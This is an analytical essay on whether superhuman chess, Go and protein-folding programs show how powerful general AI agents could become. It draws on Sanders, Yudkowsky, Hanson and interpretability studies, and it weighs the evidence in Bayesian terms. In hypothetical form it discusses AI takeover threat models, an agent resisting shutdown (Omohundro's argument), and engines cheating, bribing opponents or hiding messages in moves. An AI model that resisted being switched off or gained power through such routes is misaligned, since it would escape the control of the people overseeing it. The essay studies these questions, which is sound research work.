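# What superhuman narrow AI shows about the power of general AI agents

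## What is inferred from superhuman narrow AI, and what is the objection?

Chess programs have been stronger than any human player for about twenty years, and Go programs for about ten. Since 2020, the program AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of many proteins from their chemical sequences, a problem biologists had worked on for half a century. None of these programs has gained money, territory or influence for itself. Some writers on artificial intelligence infer from this that an AI better than people at nearly everything would probably be very good at its work but considerably less powerful than the most worried forecasters suppose. Others object that a chess program is the wrong kind of system to draw this conclusion from.

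### Engines and folding models

Stockfish is an open-source chess engine, a program that takes in a position and outputs a move and a score. The position includes where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and a few details such as castling rights. Stockfish works through the possible moves, the replies to them, and so on for many turns, dropping lines that cannot change its choice. At the end of each line, a small neural network gives a numerical estimate of how well the side to move stands. The program then works backward from these estimates to score the current position, assuming that both sides always pick their best move. In symbols, *V*(*s*) = max [−*V*(*s*′)], where *s*′ runs over the positions one move away from *s*, and the minus sign is there because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

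In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal gives the chess engine Stockfish 14 an estimated Elo rating of 3549, compared with 2853 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player. Under the Elo system, a gap that large means Carlsen would be expected to score about two points in a hundred games against Stockfish.

AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind revealed in 2017, chooses its moves differently. A large neural network takes in the position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a forecast of the game's result. A search then simulates many lines of play, concentrating on moves that the network gave a high probability or that have turned out well so far, and the program plays the move that the search explored most. AlphaZero learned without human games, starting from the rules and random play and then playing against itself. Training repeatedly adjusted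 the network to bring its forecasts closer to the real results and its move probabilities closer to how often the search explored each move.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, and KataGo is a Go program of the same family. KataGo is strong enough to give the best professionals a head start. The game designer Frank Lantz discusses a game in which the professional Shin Jinseo had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. The same learning method works for different games, but AlphaZero needed a separately trained network for chess and for Go.

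AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it can do in a cell. AlphaFold takes in the protein's amino acid sequence and similar sequences from other organisms. The similar sequences help because two positions in the chain that tend to change together over evolution often touch in the folded protein. DeepMind trained a neural network on structures that laboratories had already measured. The network uses the sequences to predict a three-dimensional coordinate for each atom, and it scores how far to trust each part of the prediction. AlphaFold outputs only these coordinates and scores, and whoever runs it chooses the protein and decides how to use the prediction.

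### Narrow and general, skill and power

All of these are narrow AI, because people built or trained each system for one kind of task. A general AI agent handles many kinds of task and pursues goals over many steps by acting through tools, software or people. A system is "superhuman" at a task if it does that task better than the best people, however well or badly it does other tasks.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that narrow and general AI are lower and higher points on a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and nobody has a principled way to weigh them against each other, so any single score for overall intelligence rests on arbitrary choices. A self-driving car's software could not submit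 a legal chess move even if its cameras could see the board, and the best chess program could not find its way to city hall. On their view, every system, including a person, is narrow in some ways and general in others, with no sharp line between narrow and general.

If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, a general agent is not simply further along the same scale of ability as a chess engine. They also warn against inferring broad capacities from excellent performance at one type of task, and I see no reason why the warning shouldn't also apply to inferring broad limits.

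Narrow AI still differs from general agents in a weaker sense, because it can handle fewer tasks and act in fewer ways.

More of the dispute depends on the difference between skill and power. Skill is how well a system does a task, and power is the ability to bring about outcomes in the world against opposition. Chess involves a limited form of power, since the opponent is trying to prevent the win, which is probably why people use it to think about conflict with AI. But the rules limit the contest to the board, and Carlsen can still close the program when he is losing to Stockfish. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, a task with no opponent, so its record shows only skill until somebody acts on its predictions.

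### The inference

Ted Sanders (2023) states the case most clearly in *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* (ANI is artificial narrow intelligence, and AGI is artificial general intelligence). The essay is an excerpt from a longer work that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, but its argument about chess does not depend on any date.

Sanders begins with physical limits that apply to any AI, however clever. It must get its energy from somewhere, its heat engines must obey the same limit on efficiency as ours, and it must move energy from where it collects it to where it uses it. Its inventions may therefore look familiar even when they are better than human ones. Sanders then treats superhuman narrow systems as a preview of general AI. Sanders would bet a life's savings that AlphaZero would win a hundred games of chess before all the world's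 grandmasters, working together, won one. But the argument focuses on what this superiority failed to bring. It runs roughly as follows, though Sanders does not number the steps.

1. In some domains AI systems already far exceed the best people.
2. Their extra skill has brought less than one might expect of a vastly superior mind. AlphaZero mostly rediscovered openings that people already played, experts can follow most of its moves, and by Sanders's estimate it would lose to a grandmaster if it started without its queen.
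3. The task itself set these limits, through its rules and through the good moves that happen to exist. More intelligence would not have removed them.
4. The world outside games sets limits of a similar kind, through physics, energy, materials and the need to run experiments.
5. So a superhuman general AI would mostly do what people already do, only faster and more efficiently, and a large enough disadvantage would still defeat it.

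Sanders illustrates the conclusion with two imagined requests to a general AI. When asked how to make more paperclips, the AI recommends good equipment, economies of scale, cheap metals and factories near their supplies, much as a management consultant would. When asked for a fusion power plant, it starts from known ways of confining plasma, runs imperfect simulations and chooses the experiments it will learn the most from, rather than producing a perfect design after a moment's thought.

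The argument depends mostly on steps 3 and 4. Someone could accept everything in the essay about chess and still doubt that the world is like chess in the relevant way. The conclusion also may not answer the fear it is meant to calm. Sanders ends by saying that intelligence is not omnipotence, but people already run companies, break into computer networks and win wars without being omnipotent. An AI that did only those things, but faster and better, might be dangerous enough to worry about. To reach "less powerful than feared", the argument has to show how much the limits would constrain an AI, as well as that they exist.

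A looser version of the inference leaves out the details of play. It is based on the fact that engines have been superhuman for decades and none has taken control of anything. This version goes directly from skill at a task to power in the world, and it is much more vulnerable to the objection.

### The objection

Critics say that the narrow systems lacked the properties that turn skill into power, the first of which is goals. Stockfish scores chess positions and returns the move with the best score. It would win more games on a faster computer, but nothing in it could lead it to try to get one, because its calculations cover only chess moves and stop when the game ends. AlphaFold doesn't choose between actions at all.

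A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict what follows from actions. A chess engine's world model covers only the board. It doesn't represent the computer the engine runs on, electricity, or money. Stockfish's search represents the opponent only as a source of strong replies, not as a person who might be tired, open to a bribe, or about to switch the machine off.

Narrow systems are just as limited in how they can act. The engine can only output a legal move, and AlphaFold can only output a set of coordinates. A general agent that had to win a chess game when it was a queen down could also alter the file that stores the position, talk its opponent into a blunder, or postpone the match until it had found a way to improve its chances. More chess skill would not give the engine these options, because none of them is a chess move.

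On this view, we would expect the same record from narrow systems whether superhuman general agents turned out to be overwhelmingly powerful or feeble. Pocket calculators, for example, have been better than people at arithmetic for decades, but nobody finds the fact that calculators haven't taken over reassuring about AI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes the intelligence of chess and Go programs as "calculator-like".

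In *All of Ege Erdil's Comments + Replies*, Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, rejects the evidence from chess on somewhat different grounds. He was responding to titotal, an amateur who had won nine games out of ten against a Stockfish without its queen. Erdil thinks the experiment gives "essentially zero information about any question of importance". He argues that chess differs from the world in important respects, so the number of extra pieces an amateur needs against Stockfish is basically useless for estimating the advantage people would need in a real confrontation with a general AI. Stockfish's developers also never trained it to beat weaker players from behind. Erdil's objection is specific to chess, and he allows in the same comment that a similar experiment in the right environment could be valuable. His claim is therefore narrower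 than the objection from missing agency, and does not by itself refute inferences from AlphaFold or from narrow AI in general.

titotal conceded a good part of this in advance. The post grants that the games reveal very little about what would correspond to an extra queen in a conflict with a real AI. It also lists features of the world that favour the more intelligent side and have no counterpart in chess, among them secret information, new technology and betrayal. One reader added underneath that a hostile AI would not announce itself while it was at its weakest, whereas a chess opponent has to sit down and start the game.

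Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would be extremely dangerous, made a different complaint in the comments on Sanders's essay. He draws the opposite lesson from games. No intelligence can beat a short program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe, because the game is too small to reward cleverness. Chess rewards cleverness more, and more complicated and poorly understood domains should reward it even more. This claim is about how the value of skill changes between domains, and its truth doesn't depend on whether chess engines are agents.

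If chess carries no information about the power of general AI, that also weakens the case for worry. The post by titotal was a reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity facing a general AI to an amateur facing a grandmaster. In that comparison, one can predict that the amateur will lose, but not how. Anyone who accepts Erdil's verdict on the queen games should give the comparison little weight as evidence, even if it works well as an illustration.

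### Two replies

Defenders of the inference have two main answers to the objection that the narrow systems lacked agency, which here means choosing and pursuing goals over time.

One reply is that skill has diminishing returns, meaning that each further increase in skill improves the outcome by less than the last. On this view, an engine has a clear aim, exact knowledge of the rules and every legal means of winning inside its game, so missing agency cannot explain why its superiority has limits there. If returns level off in the same way in the wider world, giving a very skilled system goals and tools would add less than people fear. A commenter who answered Yudkowsky under Sanders's essay went further and suggested that returns may well level off sooner in a complicated domain than in a simple one.

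The other reply is that the people and organisations operating narrow systems already supply the agency, since they decide what a system is for and act on its output. A drug company that uses AlphaFold has goals, knows a great deal about the world, and can hire staff, buy equipment and run trials. If superhuman skill turns into power once someone adds those things, then operators have already had the chance to gain that power, and what they gained is evidence about the power of general agents. Relatedly, titotal suggests that people working with a less intelligent but controllable AI might defeat a much more intelligent one that had escaped control.

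## Did these systems really lack goals, a world model and the means to act?

The objection treats quite different programs alike. A chess engine picks a move, receives the opponent's reply and picks again until the game ends, whereas AlphaFold gives one answer and stops. It therefore makes sense to check each part of the objection separately for engines and for folding models. For engines, the weakest part is the claim that they lack goals.

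### A goal that lasts one game

AlphaZero is the clearest case, because nobody wrote any chess strategy into it. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), its only feedback was a score at the end of each game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It had to use that score to learn what to do forty moves earlier.

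During training the program ran 800 simulated lines of play before every move. Call the network's move probabilities **p**, its forecast of the result *v*, and the share of the search that went to each move **π**. The search's shares are usually a better guide than **p** because they include some looking ahead. After the game, training adjusted the network's parameters *θ* to reduce

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

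The first two terms shrink as the forecasts approach the result and **p** approaches **π**, and the third keeps the parameters small.

Positions near the end of a game are the easiest to forecast, since little can still happen. Once those forecasts are decent, a search that starts a few moves earlier reaches those positions and selects the moves that lead to the good ones. The forecasts for the earlier positions then improve too, and over 44 million games the improvement spreads back to the opening. The finished program can give up its queen for a win far beyond the moves it has calculated, because the position after the sacrifice has a better forecast than the alternatives.

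*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) analyses a good example. On move 9 AlphaZero sends a bishop to attack, Black pushes a pawn one square to drive it off, and the bishop retreats to a square it could have reached directly. In one line of the search, White sacrifices its queen on move 13, which works only because that pawn has moved, so the detour has a use even though it seems to waste a move. A grandmaster who saw the same position moved the bishop directly to the retreat square. The paper describes AlphaZero's plans as having one final aim, the best result, and instrumental goals along the way, such as winning a particular piece.

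Whether this counts as having a goal depends on the definition. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman define a goal without referring to how a system works inside. A system has the goal X if, in hindsight, the simplest explanation of its actions is that it was trying to achieve X, subject to its other aims and constraints. In their example, chess experts often cannot tell at first why AlphaZero made a move, but they can often see its purpose by the end of the game.

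The bishop's detour fits this well. Saying that the program was trying to win is a short explanation that covers millions of games and lets us predict that the program will look for another route if the opponent blocks the first. A list of every number the program computed would also explain the detour, but it would be enormous and wouldn't help with the next game. Stockfish has the same goal by this standard, although it works differently inside.

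A system's power depends on whether it keeps steering toward an outcome while somebody resists, and chess engines plainly do. Some people would still say that the goal belongs to the programmers. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, argues that people define the game and the method of searching it, and that the program has no goals of its own. But the post also grants that describing algorithms in terms of goals is useful, and the argument here relies on no more than that.

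The engine's goal is small, however. Barak and Edelman class "win a chess game" as a short-term goal and reserve "long-term" for goals on the scale of taking over the world, which involve planning over long periods, great complexity and many other agents. AlphaZero's training scored each game when it ended and never rewarded a move for its effect on a later game.

Barak and Edelman also explain why this kind of training suits games better than life. Suppose each step has a probability *q* of running into a dead end, and the reward comes only after *H* steps. The chance of reaching the reward is then (1 − *q*)^*H*. If *q* is 1%, the system completes an 80-step task about 45% of the time and a 1,000-step task about 4 times in 100,000. Chess has few legal moves at each turn, and a program can return to an earlier position and try something else, which nobody can do with a company or a war. Barak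 and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that people may someday build AI with long-term goals, and a footnote adds that such goals might arise by accident from short training episodes. AlphaZero shows no sign of such goals, since the goal of winning the current game already explains what it does.

The objection that these systems lacked goals is right about AlphaFold but too strong about engines. AlphaFold falls just short of having a goal under Barak and Edelman's definition, because saying that it tries to produce accurate structures is no simpler than saying that it produces them. It never accepts a loss now for a gain later, and no opponent forces it to change its approach. If a prediction comes out badly, AlphaFold attaches a low confidence score and stops.

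### A model of the board

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero part of its world model by supplying the exact rules. Its search uses them to work out the position after each move and to recognise when a game is over. The network had to learn which positions are good, because the rules don't specify that. Several groups have since studied what chess networks represent internally.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to predict a fact about the position, such as how safe the king is, from the numbers inside the network. If the formula works on new positions, the network holds that information in a form that is easy to read off. They found many human concepts, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Early in training,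 the network's forecasts depended mostly on which side had more pieces, and only later on king safety and how freely the pieces could move. McGrath and colleagues warn that a probe shows a correlation, so a network could hold information that it never uses.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, dealt with that problem by changing values inside the network. They used the part of Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves, without its search, so any looking ahead had to happen inside the network. They gathered about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version does not. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board, for instance with one piece moved, where the original solution worked less well. They ran the network on both boards, copied the numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original one,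 and measured how much less likely the correct move became.

In hard puzzles with a single best line, Leela's choice of move depended heavily on the square where its piece would land on its following turn, which suggests that it does not judge positions only by how they look now. Overwriting what the network had computed for that square at the tenth of its fifteen layers cut the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13% on average. Overwriting whichever square unconnected with the solution had the largest effect in each puzzle would have cut it only to about 37% on average. A probe could also read off Leela's move on that following turn with 92% accuracy. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

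*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) traced Leela's look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both sides' moves, though the signal is faint by then. The network also weighs alternatives. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one line of play, Leela often switched to another. Probes picked up some information about the opponent's replies, but disrupting the squares involved in those replies had no significant direct effect on Leela's choice.

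The network does not always play a win it has found. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favoured the winning move but its last layers replaced it, usually with a quieter one. In 97% of these puzzles, the network predicted a better result after the winning move than after the move it chose. When they adjusted the network's internal numbers to steer it away from safe play, it chose the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a position where Leela's network can give checkmate at once but assigns 28.8% to the mating move and 35.8% to a pawn capture. They trace this to the network giving too much weight to defence.

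These lapses slightly complicate the earlier claim about goals. According to Sandmann and colleagues, the training target, which comes from Leela's search, would put almost all its weight on the winning move in such positions. So the network and the search together have the goal of winning, and the network alone pursues it less reliably.

The knowledge inside these programs also goes beyond what people know about chess. Schut and colleagues compared the lines that AlphaZero's search chose with those it rejected, and looked for patterns in the network that distinguished them. They kept only patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. Then they tested four grandmasters on puzzles built from these patterns, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them again on new puzzles. The share of answers that matched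 AlphaZero's rose for all four, from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. Each grandmaster saw only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, the last gain amounts to one extra puzzle solved, and there was no comparison group. Still, some of the best players in the world could learn something from the engine, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it has no model of anything.

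Everything these studies found is about chess. The features that Lin and colleagues list include enemy knights, squares a bishop can reach, squares a rook defends and threats of checkmate. Researchers who look for chess ideas will mostly find chess ideas, so the network's inputs are better evidence that its world model covers only chess. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero the last eight positions, the colour to play, the move number, and the details needed for castling and the drawing rules, but no clock and no opponent's name or rating. AlphaZero also learned only from games against itself, so it had no variety of opponents to tell apart.

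A chess network can learn something about people if that helps with the task it is trained on. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small network only to predict the next character in the text of real games. Without being told the rules, it learned to keep track of the board and to estimate how skilled the players were, presumably because strong and weak players continue differently from the same position. Karvonen found a direction in the network's internal activations that represented skill, and shifting the activations along it increased the network's win rate by up to 2.6 times.

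*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment of the same kind with the board game Othello. A network trained only to predict legal moves had formed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers edited that representation, the network's predictions changed to match. The same book reports that researchers can read the locations of cities and the dates of historical events from inside Llama-2, a general language model. What a network represents seems to depend heavily on what its data contain and what helps with its training task, and AlphaZero's data and task involved only the board.

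The same reasoning applies to AlphaFold. Information about which parts of a protein chain touch helped it in training, while information about patients, laboratories or money would not have. Unlike the chess model, AlphaFold's model has no actions among its inputs. A biologist can alter a sequence, run AlphaFold again and compare the two shapes, but it is the biologist who considers what the change would do.

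### Legal moves and other ways to win

AlphaZero can act in chess only by choosing from a list of 4,672 moves, each of which it assigns a probability. Silver and colleagues allow 73 kinds of move from each of the 64 squares: 56 horizontal, vertical or diagonal moves, 8 knight's moves, and 9 ways to promote a pawn to something other than a queen. The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest. In Go the list has 362 entries, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The chess list doesn't include resigning, so the researchers used a separate rule to end the game when AlphaZero's estimated chance of winning fell to 5%.

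A person at a chess tournament has many more options. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, an article from an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, lists what a player might do in a real match. The player could bribe the opponent with candy or promised wins in later games, drug them, or shoot them. The player could also swap pieces while nobody was looking, pay off the referees, or tamper with the cameras so that the opponent appeared to have cheated. One of the more far-fetched options at the end of the list is to use badly designed circuits as a radio to get onto a nearby wireless network. The article claims more broadly that nearly every real-world problem is "rich" in this way, with more possible strategies than people can search.

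A list like this doesn't show that anyone could carry the schemes out. Arbital's own notes point out that a pebble thrown on Earth pulls slightly on the Moon, but nobody could steer the Moon by throwing pebbles. Being able to affect an outcome physically gives no control over it unless the effect is predictable enough to aim.

The first two items on the list are choosing a move to fool this particular opponent and annoying the opponent. An engine could do both with legal moves. Stockfish doesn't choose moves for these purposes because its search assumes the opponent always makes the best reply, so it scores a trap that would catch a tired grandmaster but fail against perfect play as a mistake. Some of its apparent lack of means is therefore a lack of knowledge about people.

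AlphaFold has even less to work with, since it cannot choose its next protein.

### Adding the missing ingredients one at a time

Suppose a chess engine has to play without its queen against a grandmaster, on a computer that the organisers will switch off after the match. Sanders estimates that the engine will lose. Now suppose someone can give it a longer-term goal, a broader world model or more ways to act, at first only one at a time.

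**A longer goal alone.** Let the engine maximise its total result over the next thousand games instead of the result of this one. Its choice of move *a* now depends on

*E*[*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*₁₀₀₀ | *a*] = *E*[*z*₁ | *a*] + constant

Nothing in the engine's model connects the current move with later games, so those games add the same constant to the value of every move. The best move doesn't change, and the engine plays exactly as it did before.

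Steve Omohundro, a researcher who has long warned about AI systems that protect themselves, and the Utrecht project Responsible Intelligent Systems disagree about this case. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to avoid being turned off, because a robot that is off plays no chess. But an ordinary chess engine has no way to represent the fact that being turned off would stop it from playing. Responsible Intelligent Systems makes much the same point, that a chess program's goal means nothing outside the set of possibilities in which people defined it. More computing power or a more ambitious goal would not change that.

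Suppose we widen only the engine's world model, so that it knows about the room, the grandmaster's habits and the off switch. Its only goal is still to win this game, and it can still only make legal moves. It can now set traps for this opponent and steer toward positions the grandmaster handles badly. Its chances without the queen should improve, perhaps by a lot.

Choosing moves gives a chess engine almost no power outside the game. It could encode messages in its moves, but a position with thirty legal moves allows only about five bits per move. A forty-move game could carry about 25 characters of ordinary text, but the engine would play terribly, and someone would have to notice the message. Sending a message would also serve the engine's goal only if it helped win the game.

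Giving a chess engine more ways to act does not by itself make it more powerful. Suppose its programmers gave it access to a bank account and added a move that pays its grandmaster opponent £10,000 to resign. The rules of chess don't cover what happens after a payment, so the engine's search could not simulate it, and its network would never have learned whether paying is a good idea. Depending on how the programmers implemented the move, the engine would either never use it or use it at random.

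If we gave a chess engine slightly more means to act and a slightly larger world model, by adding a "move" that removes the opponent's queen and rules that describe the resulting position, its search would find the new move immediately and use it whenever it helped. The engine would not need a new goal. The goals "win by the rules of chess" and "reach a position that counts as won" explained its past behaviour equally well, because legal moves never let it achieve one without the other.

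Responsible Intelligent Systems concedes this and gives the example of a military drone that can identify and kill combatants. If people teach it chess, they should not be surprised when it kills its opponent. The goal that engines already have is therefore enough for cheating. But once the game is over, such an engine has no use for anything it gained.

Suppose the engine had all three, with a goal that spans years, a world model that covers people and institutions, and access to email, money and software. Omohundro's argument that it would resist being turned off would then work, because the system could represent the off switch, being off would keep it from playing future games, and it would have ways to try to prevent that.

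How much power it would have depends on how good its world model is and what it can do with its tools, and its chess rating is almost no guide to either. A mediocre chess player that understood match organisers and could use a telephone might do better in this match than Stockfish. So the combination of goals, a world model and the means to act seems necessary for lasting power outside the game, but the thought experiment cannot show that it gives a system much power. Evidence on that has to come from actual systems with all three, including general models that people have set to play chess.

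Giving AlphaFold a longer-term goal would take more work than giving the engine one, because AlphaFold doesn't choose anything. Someone would first have to build a program that proposed protein sequences, used AlphaFold to predict their shapes and kept the promising ones. The goal would then belong to that program, or to the person who wrote it.

For AlphaFold, then, the objection stands as worded on goals and means, but critics should acknowledge that it had a model of how sequences fold. For engines, they should instead say that the systems had a goal, an accurate model and every legal means of winning, but only within the game. Critics can therefore no longer blame a general lack of agency for the limits on an engine's success within a game, though they can still point out that it had no information about its opponent. The looser inference, from decades of engines never taking control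 of anything, is weaker, because no engine ever had a move that would have helped it do so.

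## When is one kind of system evidence about another?

Chess engines could act only by choosing moves, so anyone could have predicted that they would gain no power in the world. Facts that were predictable under every theory shouldn't change many minds. Probability theory makes this idea precise and helps with harder cases, such as whether a Go program's rapid improvement is a reason to worry about general AI.

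### Evidence that was bound to turn up

Let *H* be the hypothesis that superhuman general AI agents would be able to take control from people who resist them, and let *E* be something that somebody observes. The likelihood ratio is the probability of *E* if *H* is true, divided by the probability of *E* if *H* is false:

*LR* = P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)

By Bayes' rule, the odds on *H* after the observation are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio above 1 makes *H* more probable, a ratio below 1 makes it less probable, and a ratio of 1 leaves its probability unchanged.

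Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives *H* a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7. They then learn that Stockfish has never gained any power. This was practically certain whether *H* is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and their belief stays at 30%.

Perhaps *H* makes a chess engine very slightly more likely to gain power. Suppose the chance that Stockfish gains no power is 99.9% if *H* is true and 99.99% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.999, and observing that Stockfish gains no power lowers belief in *H* from 30% to 29.98%.

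Each further engine adds almost no evidence, because engines all failed to gain power for the same reason and anyone who knows about the first can predict the rest. Defenders of the inference could reply that there are many narrow systems and small amounts of evidence add up, but that would require the observations to be independent. A hundred independent observations with a likelihood ratio of 0.99 each would have a combined ratio of about 0.37, which would lower belief from 30% to 14%.

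An observation with a ratio of 0.7 would lower the odds from 0.43 to 0.30, and the probability from 30% to about 23%. To have that ratio, it must come from a situation where skill could have brought power and where we would expect different results under the two hypotheses. For example, a company might give a series of increasingly capable general agents the same small budget, and have each compete for customers against experienced people with ten times as much money. Suppose the stronger agents do hardly any better than the weaker ones. Someone might put the chance of that result at 80% if *H* is false and 56% if *H* is true, since even the strongest of these agents could be too weak to show the effect. The ratio is then 56/80, or 0.7.

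### Four parts of the claim

*H* combines at least four claims about general AI:

- **Size of the advantage:** its skills would far exceed people's.
- **Returns to skill:** the extra skill would bring much better outcomes.
- **Drive:** something would lead it to use its skill to gain power.
- **Reach:** it would have ways to act on the world.

Narrow systems are good evidence about the first of these. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI as an extinction threat from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites board games and protein prediction as evidence that AI does not stop at the human level. Within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. This would have been very surprising if human ability were close to a natural ceiling.

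Superhuman narrow systems are also some evidence about returns to skill, at least within games. A reader of *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* suggested ordering tic-tac-toe, chess and Go by how many strategies each allows, and extrapolating to domains that allow even more. Three games are too few to establish a reliable trend. But the programs that play them all lack agency, so its absence can't explain differences between the games.

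On drive and reach, engines and folding models are evidence of almost nothing, since outside their tasks they had neither.

This division also limits how much evidence about a single part can change the overall probability. If the four parts are independent and each has a probability of 74%, again for illustration, the overall probability is 30%. Evidence about returns to skill alone would have to lower that part from 74% to about 57% to bring the overall probability down to 23%. The evidence would need to be about twice as probable if returns are poor as if they are good, which is a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.47.

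The parts are not independent. A very persuasive system could talk people into giving it reach, and an ambitious owner could supply the drive. Multiplying the four probabilities may therefore underestimate the probability of *H*. Even so, evidence about one part is weaker evidence about the whole.

Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that claims about imminent superintelligence combine a view about the direction of AI with a view about its speed and scale. The success of Go programs supports the view about direction, since AI has overtaken people at one more task. But it is much weaker evidence about how soon AI will overtake them at everything else.

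### The 2017 dispute over AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began debating in 2008 how general AI would arrive. Yudkowsky thought that at some point a single AI would probably improve so fast that within weeks or hours it would be far more intelligent than anything else, an event both men call "foom". Hanson also expected rapid growth, but from an economy of AI systems that share their improvements. Much of the debate was about where ability comes from. Yudkowsky emphasised a system's basic design, or architecture, while Hanson emphasised accumulated knowledge and many specialised components.

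In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero that played only Go. It used one neural network instead of the two in earlier versions of AlphaGo, ran on four of Google's AI chips, and became superhuman after playing against itself for three days. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side of the debate in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that October.

AlphaGo Zero played better than its predecessors even though DeepMind had discarded all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to believe that this kind of knowledge would prevent AI from gaining abilities quickly. DeepMind had also pulled far ahead without buying specialised parts from a network of other companies. Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than all of them in only about two years. Yudkowsky had expected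 gains like these to come from an AI improving itself, but AlphaGo Zero did not redesign itself.

Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, but noted that people had still taken centuries to learn it. He argued that to keep believing in a slow rise, Hanson would now have to say that the real world contains facts that even a very fast AI could not learn quickly. Yudkowsky wanted that assumption written down because he thought the world would end if it was false.

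Yudkowsky also agreed that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI. He argued that if progress were going to be slow and specific to each domain, even for systems with whatever makes people general, a system without it should not have improved so quickly.

Hanson replied that the question was whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the economy. Computer science already had simple, general tools that were superhuman at particular jobs. Programs sort lists faster than any person, and linear regression, which predicts one quantity from a weighted sum of others, often beats human judgement. Hanson welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. But people solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, so he thought one more tool was hardly evidence that a broad mind would be simple, and that the structure of broad systems, such as the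 human brain, would be much better evidence.

The dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson is easier to follow as a disagreement about a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of AlphaGo Zero's rise on Yudkowsky's view divided by its probability on Hanson's. Yudkowsky says he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress, so suppose the probability on his view was only 40%. If it was 10% on Hanson's view, the ratio is 4, and someone who gave Yudkowsky's view a 30% chance beforehand should raise that to 63%. If it was 35% on Hanson's view, the ratio is 1.14, and they should raise it to only 33%. These numbers are invented, but they show that most of the dispute is about how surprised Hanson should have been.

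AlphaGo Zero should probably have surprised Hanson a little. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of both men's predictions, quotes him from the original debate as saying that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones. This claim was about tools in general, so it covered AlphaGo Zero, which seems to have needed unusually few insights. But Hanson had also said that a few insights have very wide scope, and the review notes that his view always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly. AlphaGo Zero therefore seems to be weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

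The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has since given another reason for caution. Christiano estimated that AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend in Go, but argued that such a large jump was possible because few people had invested in Go programs before. Jumps like this should be rarer in an industry where many companies already spend heavily.

### How both men judged it later

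In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson granted that AlphaGo was "a lump", since its progress did not fit a picture in which every team advances smoothly. But he thought it was no bigger than the lumps computing had produced over the previous 70 years. He recalled that people in the 1960s had expected that a machine that could play chess could do anything. He thought they had underestimated how many kinds of problem there are, and that people impressed by AlphaGo were making the same mistake.

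Hanson returned to the subject in *Foom Update* (2022). He acknowledged that recent AI systems performed well on an impressive range of tasks, but treated their features as weak evidence about much more advanced AI. These systems did practically nothing to improve themselves. The best were not far ahead of the second and third best, which he counted as weak evidence against a future where one system greatly outperforms the rest.

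*AI Risk Again* (Hanson, 2023) lists what foom would require. A small project would have to make an extremely powerful innovation and keep it from everyone else during the rise. The resulting system would have to be smarter in almost all important areas, able to coordinate its own enormous internal workings, and an agent with its own plans. For a disastrous outcome, its goals would also have to go badly wrong without its owners noticing in time. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson puts the probability of such a scenario at "much less than one percent" because it combines so many assumptions that he considers unlikely.

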